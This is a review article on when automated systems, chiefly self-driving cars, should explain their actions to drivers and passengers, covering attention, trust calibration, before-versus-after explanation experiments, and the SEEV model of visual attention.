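# When automated systems should explain themselves: timing explanations to the operator's attention

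## Why the moment of an explanation matters

Many automated systems can explain their actions. A car can announce that it is braking for a pedestrian, or a robot that it is waiting for someone to move. Research on explanation timing examines whether and when a person should receive such a message. That person may be an operator, who supervises the system and may have to act, or a passenger, who has no such duty. Bairy and Fränzle (2024) point out in *Efficiently Explained* that researchers have studied the content of explanations at length but their timing only coarsely, mostly by comparing messages given before, during and after use of a system. Most of the experiments are on automated driving, and many involve passengers.

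### A stop at a green light

A self-driving car is about to turn left at an intersection. The light is green and nothing blocks the turn, but the car stops to let an approaching emergency vehicle through. *Towards Formal Concepts for Explanation Timing and Justifications* (Bairy, Hagemann and colleagues, 2022) presents this case, and Bairy and Fränzle later built a timing algorithm on it. The car has an explanation ready, but it still has to determine when to give it to the passengers.

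If the message plays while the intersection is still some way off, the passengers do not yet know that a left turn is coming, so they cannot tell what the message refers to. They may disregard it, or other events may make them forget it before the car stops.

The same sentence works a little later, when the passengers can see the intersection. They hear that the car will stop for an emergency vehicle, so when it stops they already know why.

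Once the car has stopped, delaying the explanation makes things worse, because passengers waiting at a green light start looking for the cause themselves. They check the road ahead, the side streets, and perhaps the dashboard for a fault. Bairy and Fränzle expect this even when the message is only slightly late, and by then the passengers have already put effort into searching. Without a message, they keep searching until someone spots the emergency vehicle or the car drives off.

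One real experiment comes close to this thought experiment. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality. In one event, an emergency vehicle appeared while the passenger was doing a phone task with regular breaks. An immediate message about it scored about 6 out of 7 for appropriateness, the highest mark of any event, and between 1.9 and 2.5 for interruption. An equally prompt message about a mild slowdown, given while the passenger was watching a video, scored 3.7 for appropriateness and 4.4 for interruption. The events differed both in importance and in what the passenger was doing, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it does show that explaining as soon as possible is a poor general rule.

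An early explanation can also be incomplete. Bairy and Fränzle (2023), in *Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model*, describe a car that slows for something ahead before its sensors can tell whether it is a cyclist or a deer. If the car announces a hazard at once, the passenger may start looking to see what it is, but if the car waits until its sensors have identified the hazard, the passenger may already have started looking.

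### Explanations, alarms and instructions

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines an explanation as any intelligible information, written, spoken or visual, that gives all or part of the reason why something happened. *A Transparency Paradox* (2024), a study of passengers, adopts this definition. Experiments on timing usually need a narrower definition, in which an explanation is a message from an automated system about what it is doing or about to do and, usually, why.

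The reason for an automated action matters a good deal to the operator. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) separates "how" information (the car braked) from "why" information (there is an obstacle ahead) and combines the two in its own explanations. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) describe a 2015 driving experiment by Koo and colleagues in which the car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who heard only the "how" information tried to take back control without understanding why the car had acted.

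An alarm, such as a chime, draws attention to a hazard without explaining the system's behavior. An instruction, such as "Brake!", tells the person what to do. An explanation gives the reason for the system's behavior, as in "I am braking because a child has run into the road." Real messages mix these types. For example, a takeover request instructs the driver of an automated vehicle to resume control and may include a reason. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) nevertheless classify it as a "reactive" explanation in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*.

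The distinction between instructions and explanations matters because some experiments use instructions as stand-ins for explanations. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) define a simple explanation as one or two words, such as "Stop!" or "Turn Left". Their participants played a computer game in which the name of a colour on the screen showed them which coins to collect, but not why. A person who has to take in a whole sentence and match it to a traffic scene will probably need longer than these players did, so their times are best read as a minimum. Bairy and colleagues concede that their abbreviated messages offer little insight into richer ones.

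Formal definitions differ in whether they mention time at all. Grundt, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour*, work with a definition in five parts: the phenomenon to explain, the context, the audience, the goal and the means of producing the explanation. The moment enters only through the context, which for them is the current traffic situation. Atakishiyev and colleagues give time its own place and write the explanatory information as

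$$I_e = (s, a, f, t)$$

where $s$ is the traffic scenario, $a$ the action that the car chose, $f$ the factor that caused the choice and $t$ the time of delivery. At the green light, $s$ is the left turn, $a$ the stop and $f$ the emergency vehicle. Hold those fixed and vary $t$, and the early, timely and late versions of the story follow.

For some audiences, the timing of an explanation hardly matters. Omeiza and colleagues recall the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. Investigators need to know what the vehicle detected and which rules it acted on, and this information is still useful to them a week later, but someone inside a moving car has only seconds to use an explanation.

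### What a person can take in

Attention is limited, and a message has to compete for it. *A discrete-event simulation model for driver performance assessment* (2020) gives a simulated driver limited thinking and visual capacity, measured in points. Checking the speedometer takes 1.4 seconds and uses 4.6 points of thinking capacity and 4.0 points of visual capacity, and the driver can start the task only if the total in use stays below 10 for each. A task that the driver initiates can wait in a queue until capacity is free, but the simulation drops a spoken message from the car at once if the driver's capacity is taken. This rule is too harsh, since a real driver might catch half the sentence or ask to hear it again. But speech does pass whether or not anyone is free to listen, so a system that chooses when to speak needs some estimate of the person's attention state, meaning what the person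 is attending to and how much capacity is left over.

People may forget even a message they understood. Working memory, which holds information while people use it, has room for only a few items, and new events displace old ones. This is how the passengers at the green light can understand an early explanation and still be puzzled when the car stops.

Mental workload is the share of this limited capacity that a person's current tasks use. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a test of a workstation from which people help automated vehicles remotely. The researchers added a second task to increase the participants' workload, reasoning that it drew on the same capacity as the main job. Participants reported higher workload as the second task became harder.

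Researchers usually measure self-reported workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A version for drivers, the driving activity load index, replaces these with attention, visual, auditory and temporal demand, interference and stress. Both depend on people judging their own state, and researchers usually hand them out after the task. Avetisyan and colleagues collected workload ratings once, after participants had watched all six driving scenes. Researchers can use such a rating to tell whether one style of explanation felt more demanding than another, but not whether the load peaked two seconds before a manoeuvre or two seconds after it, which matters most for a theory of timing.

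If a person has the capacity to take in a message, situation awareness describes what they then know. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Avetisyan and colleagues tested each level by freezing a driving video and asking viewers which road user was in front of the car, what in the situation called for attention, and what would need extra attention if the video resumed. At the green light, perception means noticing the emergency vehicle, comprehension means seeing that the car is giving way to it, and projection means expecting the car to move off once the vehicle has passed.

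Better understanding can take work. The 340 participants in that study, who watched videos and never had to act, reported the highest trust but also higher workload when the explanation covered both perception and comprehension. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these participants were actively interpreting what they saw, which would make the extra workload a sign of engagement rather than strain, but this cannot be determined from the ratings.

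### Trust that fits the system

Many studies of explanations report trust as their main result, but a higher score is good only if people's trust matches what the system can do. Omeiza and colleagues call the process of reaching that match trust calibration. People who trust a system too little don't use it when it would help them, and those who trust it too much rely on it for things it cannot do.

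The same rise in a trust score can be good or bad. A passenger who wrongly blames a stop at a green light on a broken sensor trusts the car less than it deserves, and an explanation that raises this trust corrects an error. But if a car sometimes misses pedestrians, a message that makes the supervising driver more comfortable may lead the driver to look away from the road. Avetisyan and colleagues cite the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which the driver was occupied with a phone, did not notice a pedestrian crossing and failed to take over. They attribute drivers' failure to monitor automated cars mostly to excessive trust. Researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of rise if they measure trust without varying, or at least measuring, how well the system performs.

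Some messages invite unwarranted trust. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes an explanation that its system generated as the car approached a traffic light. It opens with a reason ("I'm slowing down slightly because we're approaching a traffic light just ahead") and ends by assuring the passenger that safety is the car's top priority. The passenger learns something from the opening about what the car has detected, but the assurance doesn't help them judge whether the car is safe, because a car that drives badly could give the same one.

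An explanation that comes before the emergency vehicle is in view is a prediction the passengers can check, since the vehicle either appears or does not. Once they have seen the vehicle, the message is much weaker evidence that the system detected it. Silence gives no evidence either way, and one participant in the study by Hamid and colleagues complained that it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

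### Supervising, standing by or riding

The effect a badly timed message can have depends on the person's duty. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard scheme for road vehicles, defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For explanation timing, these levels fall into three groups by duty. Up to Level 2, the person is the driver and must supervise whatever the car does by itself. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the person can simply ride, though at Level 4 this is true only within set limits, such as a mapped area.

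The levels describe the role the design expects of the person. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one person can be a supervisor on a side street and a passenger on the motorway twenty minutes later.

The passengers at the green light have nothing to decide, so a failed explanation only puzzles or annoys them for a moment. With a supervising driver, the same failure could be dangerous, because a driver who sees a green light and no reason to wait may press the accelerator and pull out in front of the emergency vehicle. At Level 3, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, put the usual length of a takeover at a few seconds, and any reason given with the takeover request has to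 fit into that time. Much of the evidence comes from passengers, so it is of little use for predicting how an operator would fare under that pressure.

### The cost of a message and the cost of silence

Every method for choosing when to explain weighs two kinds of effort. Processing a message takes effort, even when the listener already knows its content or will forget it a minute later. Without a message, the person may search for the cause, which also takes effort. Bairy and Fränzle assume that searching generally takes more effort than listening. Their argument depends on this assumption, because if listening took more effort, a car designed to minimize its passengers' effort would never speak. They don't yet have measurements to support the assumption, and they describe the effort values in their algorithm as educated guesses.

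The evidence from passengers is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't show how much each side matters. When Hamid and colleagues kept the car silent about a pedestrian crossing that the passenger could see, ratings of interruption fell from 3.7 to 1.5 on the seven-point scale, and ratings of usefulness fell from 4.7 to 2.4. Passengers' pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres on average during the silent crossing but narrowed slightly when the message played. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that passengers still responded to the event without narration. The widening could also mean that passengers were searching for the cause, since pupils widen with mental effort, but they widen with excitement too.

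The drawbacks of staying silent and of explaining both vary. Someone who has ridden in the same car for months will be puzzled less often, so silence does less harm. Small corrections of speed puzzle hardly anyone, and in the work on the 2026 framework with the traffic-light message, explaining them added little. A steady stream of explanations is riskier for drivers of partly automated cars. Atakishiyev and colleagues, citing Koo and colleagues, report that it can overload them and distract them from the road.

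When an explanation is useful also depends on why a person wants it. A questionnaire in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) let participants choose among several reasons, including wanting to know what the car would do next and wanting to know what they had missed when it surprised them. The first reason requires an explanation before the car acts, while the second arises only after the car has done something surprising.

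The tradeoff is different for operators, because searching for the cause of a stop has some value for them. A passenger gains little by looking around, but a supervising driver who does so is checking the road, which is the driver's job. A system tuned only to keep workload low could discourage the driver from looking.

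## Experiments on explaining before or after an action

The most direct way to study timing is to have a car explain some of its actions beforehand and others afterwards, then compare how people respond. Researchers who have reviewed this work generally recommend explaining first. The evidence for that advice is weaker than the number of citations suggests, because in most of the experiments cited for it, the car never explained its actions afterwards. The main driving experiment that compared the two had 32 participants, none of whom had to drive.

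### Messages ahead of automatic braking

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014; later authors usually date it to 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which 64 students drove a simulated car along a 12-kilometre course. The students controlled the steering and speed, but the car braked by itself when it was about to hit something. For some students, it braked without a message. For others, a voice gave one of three messages about one second before the car braked: "Car is braking" (how), "Obstacle ahead" (why), or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both).

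The groups differed on only one of six driving measures, how often the car ran over the edge of the road. This happened most to drivers who heard only "Car is braking", 2.81 times on average, and least to those who heard both the action and the reason, 1.06 times. The effect of giving the reason depended on whether the message also announced the action (F(1, 60) = 6.92, p < 0.01). F compares the differences between conditions with the ordinary scatter in the data, and p is the probability of a result at least this large if the conditions made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

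Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car had taken charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Avetisyan and colleagues describe attempts to take back control, but the original paper does not mention any, and the passivity it suggests is close to the opposite of such attempts.

The students accepted the car more when it gave a reason (24.3 against 21.4 on the acceptance index; F(1, 60) = 4.79, p < 0.05). According to Koo and colleagues, the students who received the combined message drove most safely but felt worst, perhaps because they had two things to process at once. The emotional result is doubtful because the paper defines higher scores as better feelings, yet the group it describes as feeling worst has the highest average. The published p-value, below 0.001, also doesn't match the reported F of 5.90,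 which corresponds to about 0.02.

Every message in this experiment came before the braking. Koo and colleagues call this advance notice "feedforward", as opposed to feedback, which comes after the event. They argue that drivers need feedforward to respond properly and to trust that the car has a good reason for taking control. But the experiment had no feedback group, so it did not test this claim.

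The messages probably also differed in timing, because they differed in length. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes roughly a second. If the voice started one second before the brakes, that message ended just as the car began to slow. The combined message, at seven words, takes almost three seconds, so drivers would have heard the reason when the car was already braking. Some of the bad feeling that Koo and colleagues attributed to too much information may have come from hearing the reason too late.

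Two later studies also used early messages. Koo, Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations*, again used a simulator with automatic braking and added a voice alert before the car braked. According to *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), drivers who heard it were less anxious and more alert, felt more in control and liked the car better. In 2017 Forster, Naujoks and Neukum tested speech that explained what an automated car was about to do. *From the Head or the Heart?* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2021) reports that the speech led to higher trust than no explanation on every dimension. The speech also made the car seem more human, which could have raised trust regardless of when the voice spoke.

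Du and colleagues reviewed four earlier studies, only one of which gave explanations late. In that study, a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers heard the reason for a takeover request after the request. They understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more. Du and colleagues infer that timing explains the mixed results across the four studies, because early explanations raised trust and late ones did not.

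These studies differed in more than timing. Forster and colleagues' car gave both the action and the reason, while Körber and colleagues' car gave only the reason. Körber and colleagues' study and the 2016 braking study are the closest match in content, since both gave only reasons, but the car in the first had just handed control to the driver, while the car in the second had just braked on the driver's behalf. Du and colleagues also classify the 2015 experiment inconsistently, listing it among the failures in their introduction and among the successes in their discussion.

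### The Michigan experiment

To compare early and late explanations directly, Du and colleagues put 32 people, aged 27 on average, in a Nissan Versa surrounded by projected road scenes. They told the participants that the car could drive safely in all situations, and as well as an average human would. Although Du and colleagues call them drivers, the participants were effectively passengers once the automation was on. They could not take the wheel and did not need to watch the road.

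Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, in an order that varied from person to person. On every drive the car responded to three surprises, involving another vehicle, a police car and a change of route. It handled them differently on each drive:

- On one drive it gave no explanation.
- On another it explained itself seven seconds before acting, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
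- On another it explained itself within one second after acting, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- On another it gave the reason and then, seven seconds later, asked for permission, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" If the person refused, it did not act.

After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car, how much they liked it, their anxiety and their workload (using the NASA-TLX). After all four drives, they ranked the drives by trust. In the table below, the second column shows the test of whether the four conditions differed at all, and the remaining columns compare the early explanation with each alternative. In every comparison with p below 0.05, the early explanation did better.

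| Outcome | All four conditions | Early vs. none | Early vs. late | Early vs. permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | F(3, 93) = 4.814, p = .008 | p = .013 | p = .018 | p = .04 |
| Trust ranking | χ²(3) = 49.462, p < .001 | p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .308 |
| Preference | F(3, 93) = 3.661, p = .027 | p = .013 | none reported | p = .031 |
| Workload | F(3, 93) = 2.233, p = .09 | – | – | – |
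| Anxiety | F(3, 93) = 0.525, p = .666 | – | – | – |

Du and colleagues also averaged the early and late explanations and compared the result with giving no explanation. They found no significant difference in trust (F(1, 31) = 0.506, p = .482) or preference (F(1, 31) = 1.279, p = .267). Explanations can still be useful, since the average mixes a condition that raised trust with one that apparently did not. But the result counts against the idea that any explanation is better than none.

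The paper concludes that people preferred the car when it explained itself before acting rather than after, but the only significant differences in preference it reports are between explaining early and staying silent, and between explaining early and asking permission. The evidence that early explanations are better than late ones therefore comes from the trust ratings. A significant difference in preference would have added little, because preference correlated so strongly with trust (0.78) that the two questionnaires were probably measuring much the same thing.

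The rankings appear to separate the four methods far more clearly than the ratings do, but the wording of the question may have contributed to this. Participants ranked the methods under descriptions such as "No information provided" and "Information provided before events". Someone who had hardly noticed the timing during the drives could still choose the description that sounded best.

More seriously, each condition had its own set of events. With early explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, rerouted around traffic and stopped for a police car. With late ones, it changed lanes twice, once because of a truck that had stopped abruptly. Changing the order of the drives does not remove this difference, because the truck always came with a late explanation. People may simply trust a car less after a sudden lane change than after it slows down.

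The lack of an effect on workload is not very surprising, because participants had nothing to do and their workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Average anxiety was also low, at 2.6 out of 7. Du and colleagues calculate that 32 participants gave them a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a small one. They suggest that the 2016 braking study found lower anxiety because its participants were controlling the car when it overrode them. If so, explanations may matter more to operators than this experiment can show.

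The car behaved reasonably in every event, so the extra trust was probably deserved. But early explanations might raise trust just as much in a car that made mistakes.

Researchers often cite a pilot for this experiment as separate support. *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) reported early results from eight people in the same four conditions, with the same lead times. Trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 with early explanations and 5.6 in each of the other conditions. None of the differences was significant, and Haspiel and colleagues declined to draw conclusions. Their study was still in progress, so the eight participants may well be among the later 32. However, the pilot made the person in the car responsible for monitoring the road, a duty that Du and colleagues' participants did not have.

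Avetisyan and colleagues recommend explaining before the action, citing Koo and colleagues, Haspiel and colleagues, and Du and colleagues. Koo and colleagues did not test explanations given after the action, and Haspiel and colleagues found no significant results, so of the three, only the experiment by Du and colleagues supports the recommendation.

### Uncertainty reduction and its limits

Du and colleagues took their predictions from uncertainty reduction theory, which communication researchers developed to describe encounters between strangers. In this theory, uncertainty means being unable to tell what someone else will do. People look for information to reduce it, and as it falls, their trust rises.

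The theory gave three predictions for the car. Any explanation should raise trust, because it supplies information about the car's behavior. Explaining before the action should raise trust more, because it also lets people prepare and makes the action less startling. Having the car ask permission should raise trust the most, because a person who can veto an action has little doubt about what will happen, although having to decide should add to workload.

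Only the second prediction was supported, and only partly. Explanations as a group did no better than giving no explanation. Asking permission led to lower trust ratings than simply explaining early, although the two did not differ significantly in the rankings. Participants also rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent (p = .041), and Du and colleagues suggest that it seemed unable to decide for itself. They also credit the theory with explaining lower workload and anxiety, but their tests found no significant difference in either.

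Part of the theory holds up if we separate what the car will do from why it will do it, since a passenger may not know either. An early explanation can tell the passenger both. After a lane change, the passenger has already seen what the car did, so a late explanation can add only the reason. Since the theory defines uncertainty in terms of actions, it gives little reason to expect much from late explanations. This would account for the weak result when Du and colleagues averaged early and late messages. It doesn't account for the failure of permission, or for the unchanged anxiety, which should have fallen if early messages work by preventing a startle.

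Alternatively, people may treat an explanation as evidence of the car's competence. A message that comes before the hazard is visible, as with the emergency vehicle at the green light, is stronger evidence that the car detected the hazard than one that comes afterwards. A request for permission may suggest that the car is unsure. This account fits the trust ratings without assuming any change in anxiety. It also implies that an early explanation should lower trust when it turns out to be wrong, but the experiment could not test this because the car's explanations were always right.

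The competence account concerns what Zhang and colleagues call cognitive trust, which rests on reasons to think that someone or something is trustworthy. They distinguish it from affective trust, an emotional bond, and propose an online experiment on whether timing affects the two differently. Their review also includes a 2018 master's thesis by Hatfield, in which an explanation made no difference to trust when the car faced a forced moral choice. This result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which information leads directly to trust, since people may fully understand a decision and still not trust the car that made it.

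### Explaining before, after or both times

For AI systems that make judgements rather than drive cars, the best time to explain may depend on whether the judgement is sound. In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) ran a study with 303 people in which an AI system either did or did not show bias, and explanations came before the judgement, after it or at both times. Early explanations seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and late ones when it was not. Perhaps an early explanation tells people what to watch for, which is useful mainly when something is wrong.

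A designer can't easily act on that result, because one who knew that a system was biased would presumably fix the bias first. Explaining both before and after the action avoids the choice. It tended to produce higher perceived trust calibration whether or not the system was biased, although it raised concerns about redundancy.

Chen and colleagues measured perceived calibration, which is people's own sense of how well calibrated their trust is, and people can be wrong about that. Someone who trusts a biased system far too much may feel that this trust is exactly right. It would be evidence of actual calibration if people given both explanations trusted the biased system less, and the unbiased one more, than other participants did.

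In the two studies of AI diagnosis in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, explanations could improve patients' satisfaction at the critical points when the AI was making errors, but often made no difference at other points. The researchers add that explaining something people already understand may make them think they have misunderstood it, since there would otherwise be no need to explain it.

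This is a reason to be careful about having a car always explain itself twice. A passenger who understood the first message gains little from the second. A second explanation makes more sense when the first failed, such as when the passenger was on the phone or the car did something other than what it had announced. Neither Chen and colleagues' study nor the diagnosis studies involved operating a vehicle, so they provide little evidence about how a supervising driver would cope with two messages.

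### Does better timing improve situation awareness?

Researchers often justify early explanations by saying that they improve situation awareness. The idea is reasonable. A driver who hears "obstacle ahead" before the car brakes can look for the obstacle, work out what it means and expect the car to slow down, which covers all three of Endsley's levels. To test the idea, an experiment has to vary the timing of an explanation and also measure awareness. The studies so far stop short of this:

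| Study | When the explanation came | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues, 2015 | About 1 second before | Assumed: they use it to interpret the results |
| Koo and colleagues, 2016 | Before braking | No result; alertness rose |
| Forster and colleagues, 2017 | Before the action | No result; trust, usability and human-likeness rose |
| Haspiel and colleagues | 7 seconds before, or up to 1 second after | No result; they recorded gaze but report only attitudes |
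| Du and colleagues | 7 seconds before, or up to 1 second after | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Before, after or both | No result; they asked about understanding of the AI system |

Koo and colleagues came closest to including awareness in their explanation. They suggest that "Car is braking" left drivers wondering why, and that this gap in awareness led to the unsafe driving. But they also suggest that drivers had become passive, and they could not distinguish between the two explanations because they did not measure awareness.

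Other researchers have measured awareness without varying the timing. Avetisyan and colleagues note a lack of direct evidence that explanations in earlier studies improved awareness, and conclude from their freeze-frame questions that their own explanations did. However, an explanation can give away the answer to such a question. If a message mentions a pedestrian and the next question asks which road user is in front of the car, a correct answer may show only that the viewer remembers the message. The score would then overstate the awareness of a driver who heard about the pedestrian but never looked for one.

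Some evidence suggests that awareness matters when people do have to act. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns silent failures, in which the automation stops working properly without warning the driver. Situation awareness differed between the interface designs (F(3, 40) = 5.11, p = .002), and drivers with higher awareness took over with more time to spare (F(1, 235) = 4.85, p = .03). The second result is a correlation, so it may partly reflect careful drivers who would have noticed more and reacted sooner with any interface. The analysis compared interfaces, lighting and driving scenarios, but not the timing of explanations.

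Another study, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, inferred awareness from people's predictions. Researchers put safety drivers in a real automated vehicle on a private track and waited for it to do something surprising. They asked the drivers what the car would have done if the situation had been different, both before and after the drivers considered the system's explanation. The researchers expected better predictions to show a better mental model and, "by extension", better situation awareness. Predicting a car's behavior is close to Endsley's third level, so this is a sensible measure of part of awareness, but it doesn't show whether the driver has seen a cyclist on the left. The drivers were also thinking aloud about events that had already surprised them, which is a very different task from taking in an explanation in the seconds before the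 car acts.

The claim that good timing improves situation awareness is therefore plausible but untested. An early message could even reduce awareness if a driver relied on it and stopped watching the road.

### How many seconds ahead

*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, selected 59 of 266 articles from 2000 to April 2024. It concludes that cars should explain their actions before taking them, and that the best timing needs further study. It also found that explaining the reasoning works better than describing the action, which agrees with Koo and colleagues' results on acceptance.

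In *PsyLingXAV* (2025), Zadeh, Li and colleagues at the same Queensland centre made the stronger claim that early explanations reduce anxiety and workload more effectively than late ones. Du and colleagues' experiment does not support this, since it found no significant difference in either outcome. The 2016 braking study did find lower anxiety, but in comparison with no explanation.

Zadeh and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, also report differences by age. Older drivers favor a car that asks permission, while younger and middle-aged drivers trust such a car less. Late explanations reduce trust most among middle-aged and older drivers. The main experiments are therefore limited by their young samples. Koo and colleagues' students in the first braking experiment were between 18 and 27, and Du and colleagues' participants were not much older on average.

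The one-second and seven-second lead times in these experiments are hard to compare directly, because the one-second messages went to drivers just before an emergency stop, while the seven-second messages went to passengers before milder actions. Counted from the start of the message, the seven seconds also include the time it takes to speak. "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." takes between two and three seconds, so a listener has only four or five seconds left before the action. A longer explanation with the same lead time would leave even less.

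A car also can't always explain an action seven seconds ahead. At 65 miles per hour it covers about 200 metres in that time, so it must have detected the problem and selected a response from that far away. This is realistic for a traffic jam reported on the network, but not for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. In an emergency the practical choice may be between a very short early message and a fuller late one, and Du and colleagues did not test very short early messages.

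As of late 2026, no driving experiment appears to have tested the same explanation at several lead times, such as two, five and ten seconds, and no meta-analysis appears to have estimated the best one. Bairy and colleagues, who tested timing under different workloads in their coin-collecting game, still describe the optimal timing as unclear. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the estimated risk in traffic, rather than a fixed interval, to control when passengers receive explanations.

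Researchers have studied takeover requests more systematically. In one study in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people in a driving simulator received a request 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation stopped driving. They were doing a visual search or a peripheral detection task when the request came, and could take control at any time by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The researchers monitored situation awareness with an eye tracker and an EEG headset. These can show where people look and how the electrical activity in their brains changes, but they give only indirect evidence of what people understand.

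This design varies lead time in a way that research on explanations has not, and its participants had to act. Its best interval would still not apply directly to explanations, because a takeover request is an instruction and these participants also saw a countdown to when the car would stop driving. Someone who hears "Emergency vehicle approaching" has to find the vehicle and work out how the car will respond, usually without knowing how many seconds are left.

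## How the SEEV model predicts where an operator looks

The time a driver needs to find an emergency vehicle depends partly on where they are looking when the message comes. A driver already watching the side street may see the vehicle at once, while one reading a phone has to look up first. With a fixed lead time, both drivers get the message equally far in advance.

The SEEV model uses four terms (salience, effort, expectancy and value) to predict how people divide their visual attention among areas of interest, such as the road ahead, the mirrors and a display. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the model in studies of pilots, and Bairy and Fränzle later built it into an algorithm for timing explanations.

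### From dials to cockpits

Around 1950, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings. They treated the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and the length of each look as a measure of how hard the instrument was to read. Designers used the results to move the most-watched instruments to the middle of the panel (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018, *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*).

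John Senders, who studied instrument monitoring in the 1950s and 1960s, explained frequent looks differently. The reading of a fast-moving pointer soon goes out of date, so anyone keeping track of it has to look often. Senders calculated how often using the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from signal processing. If a signal's bandwidth, the frequency of its fastest component, is $W$ hertz (cycles per second), an observer needs at least $2W$ readings per second to reconstruct the signal. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 hertz therefore needs a look about every 1.6 seconds.

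In an experiment published in 1964, five students watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz, for an hour a day over 30 days. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of glances per second at each dial, $G$, rose almost in a straight line with bandwidth:

$$G = 0.05 + 2.44W$$

The slope is a little above the 2 that the theorem requires, and the correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line. But in later experiments with six dials, the line was much flatter:

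$$G = 0.18 + 0.61W$$

For the fastest dial (0.48 hertz), this gives 0.47 glances per second, about half what the theorem requires. For the slowest (0.03 hertz), it gives 0.20, more than three times the requirement. Senders suspected people forgot the readings of the slow dials and went back to check them, which left less time for the fast ones.

Senders's results cast doubt on the idea that pilots look most at what is most important. As Eisma and colleagues explain, the psychologist Neville Moray suggested that Fitts's pilots may have often looked at some instruments simply because their pointers moved fast. Fitts and colleagues had not recorded the readings, so nobody could check. SEEV later had separate terms for the two explanations, expectancy for how often something changes and value for how much it matters.

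Jaime Carbonell had already combined the two in a model of instruments queueing for the pilot's attention. An instrument's risk is the chance that its reading has passed a limit, multiplied by the harm that missing this would cause. The risk grows with the time since the pilot last looked at the instrument, and the pilot should look at the one with the highest risk. In *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) tested this model and the sampling theorem with three pilots in a flight simulator. They wanted to help designers estimate in advance how much work a set of instruments would impose.

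In the technical report *Pilot Task Management*, Wickens, Helleberg and colleagues (2001) tested an "expected value" model of how pilots scan a cockpit. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003) applied a model from an earlier experiment to 12 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. The pilots had to fly the aircraft, watch for other traffic and read back messages. They received information about traffic and their flight by voice, on a display, or both.

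The model accounted for 94% of the variance in where the pilots looked, and for 90% in a second validation experiment. The model came from earlier work, so these figures are less likely to reflect tuning to the same pilots. Showing the information on a display had a modest drawback compared with voice, because it led pilots to look down into the cockpit. A written explanation in a car could have the same drawback.

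### The four terms

In *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5* (2009), Gore, Hooey and colleagues added SEEV to software that simulates people operating aircraft and other machines. The cockpit examples below are theirs.

| Term | What it measures | In a cockpit | In a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | How strongly an event catches the eye | An indicator that flashes when another aircraft comes too close | Brake lights coming on in the car ahead |
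| Effort | How far the eyes or head have to move | An overhead panel, compared with a head-up display | A phone in the cup holder, compared with the speedometer |
| Expectancy | How often the person expects new information there | The horizon line on the attitude indicator in turbulence | The road ahead in dense traffic |
| Value | How much the information matters, or the cost of missing it | Airspeed, which helps prevent a stall | A pedestrian crossing, compared with the name of a song |

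Salience and effort depend mostly on the surroundings, so researchers call them bottom-up factors. Expectancy and value are top-down factors because they depend on what a person knows and is trying to do. A newcomer to a cockpit sees the same flashing light as an experienced pilot but may not know which instruments are about to change.

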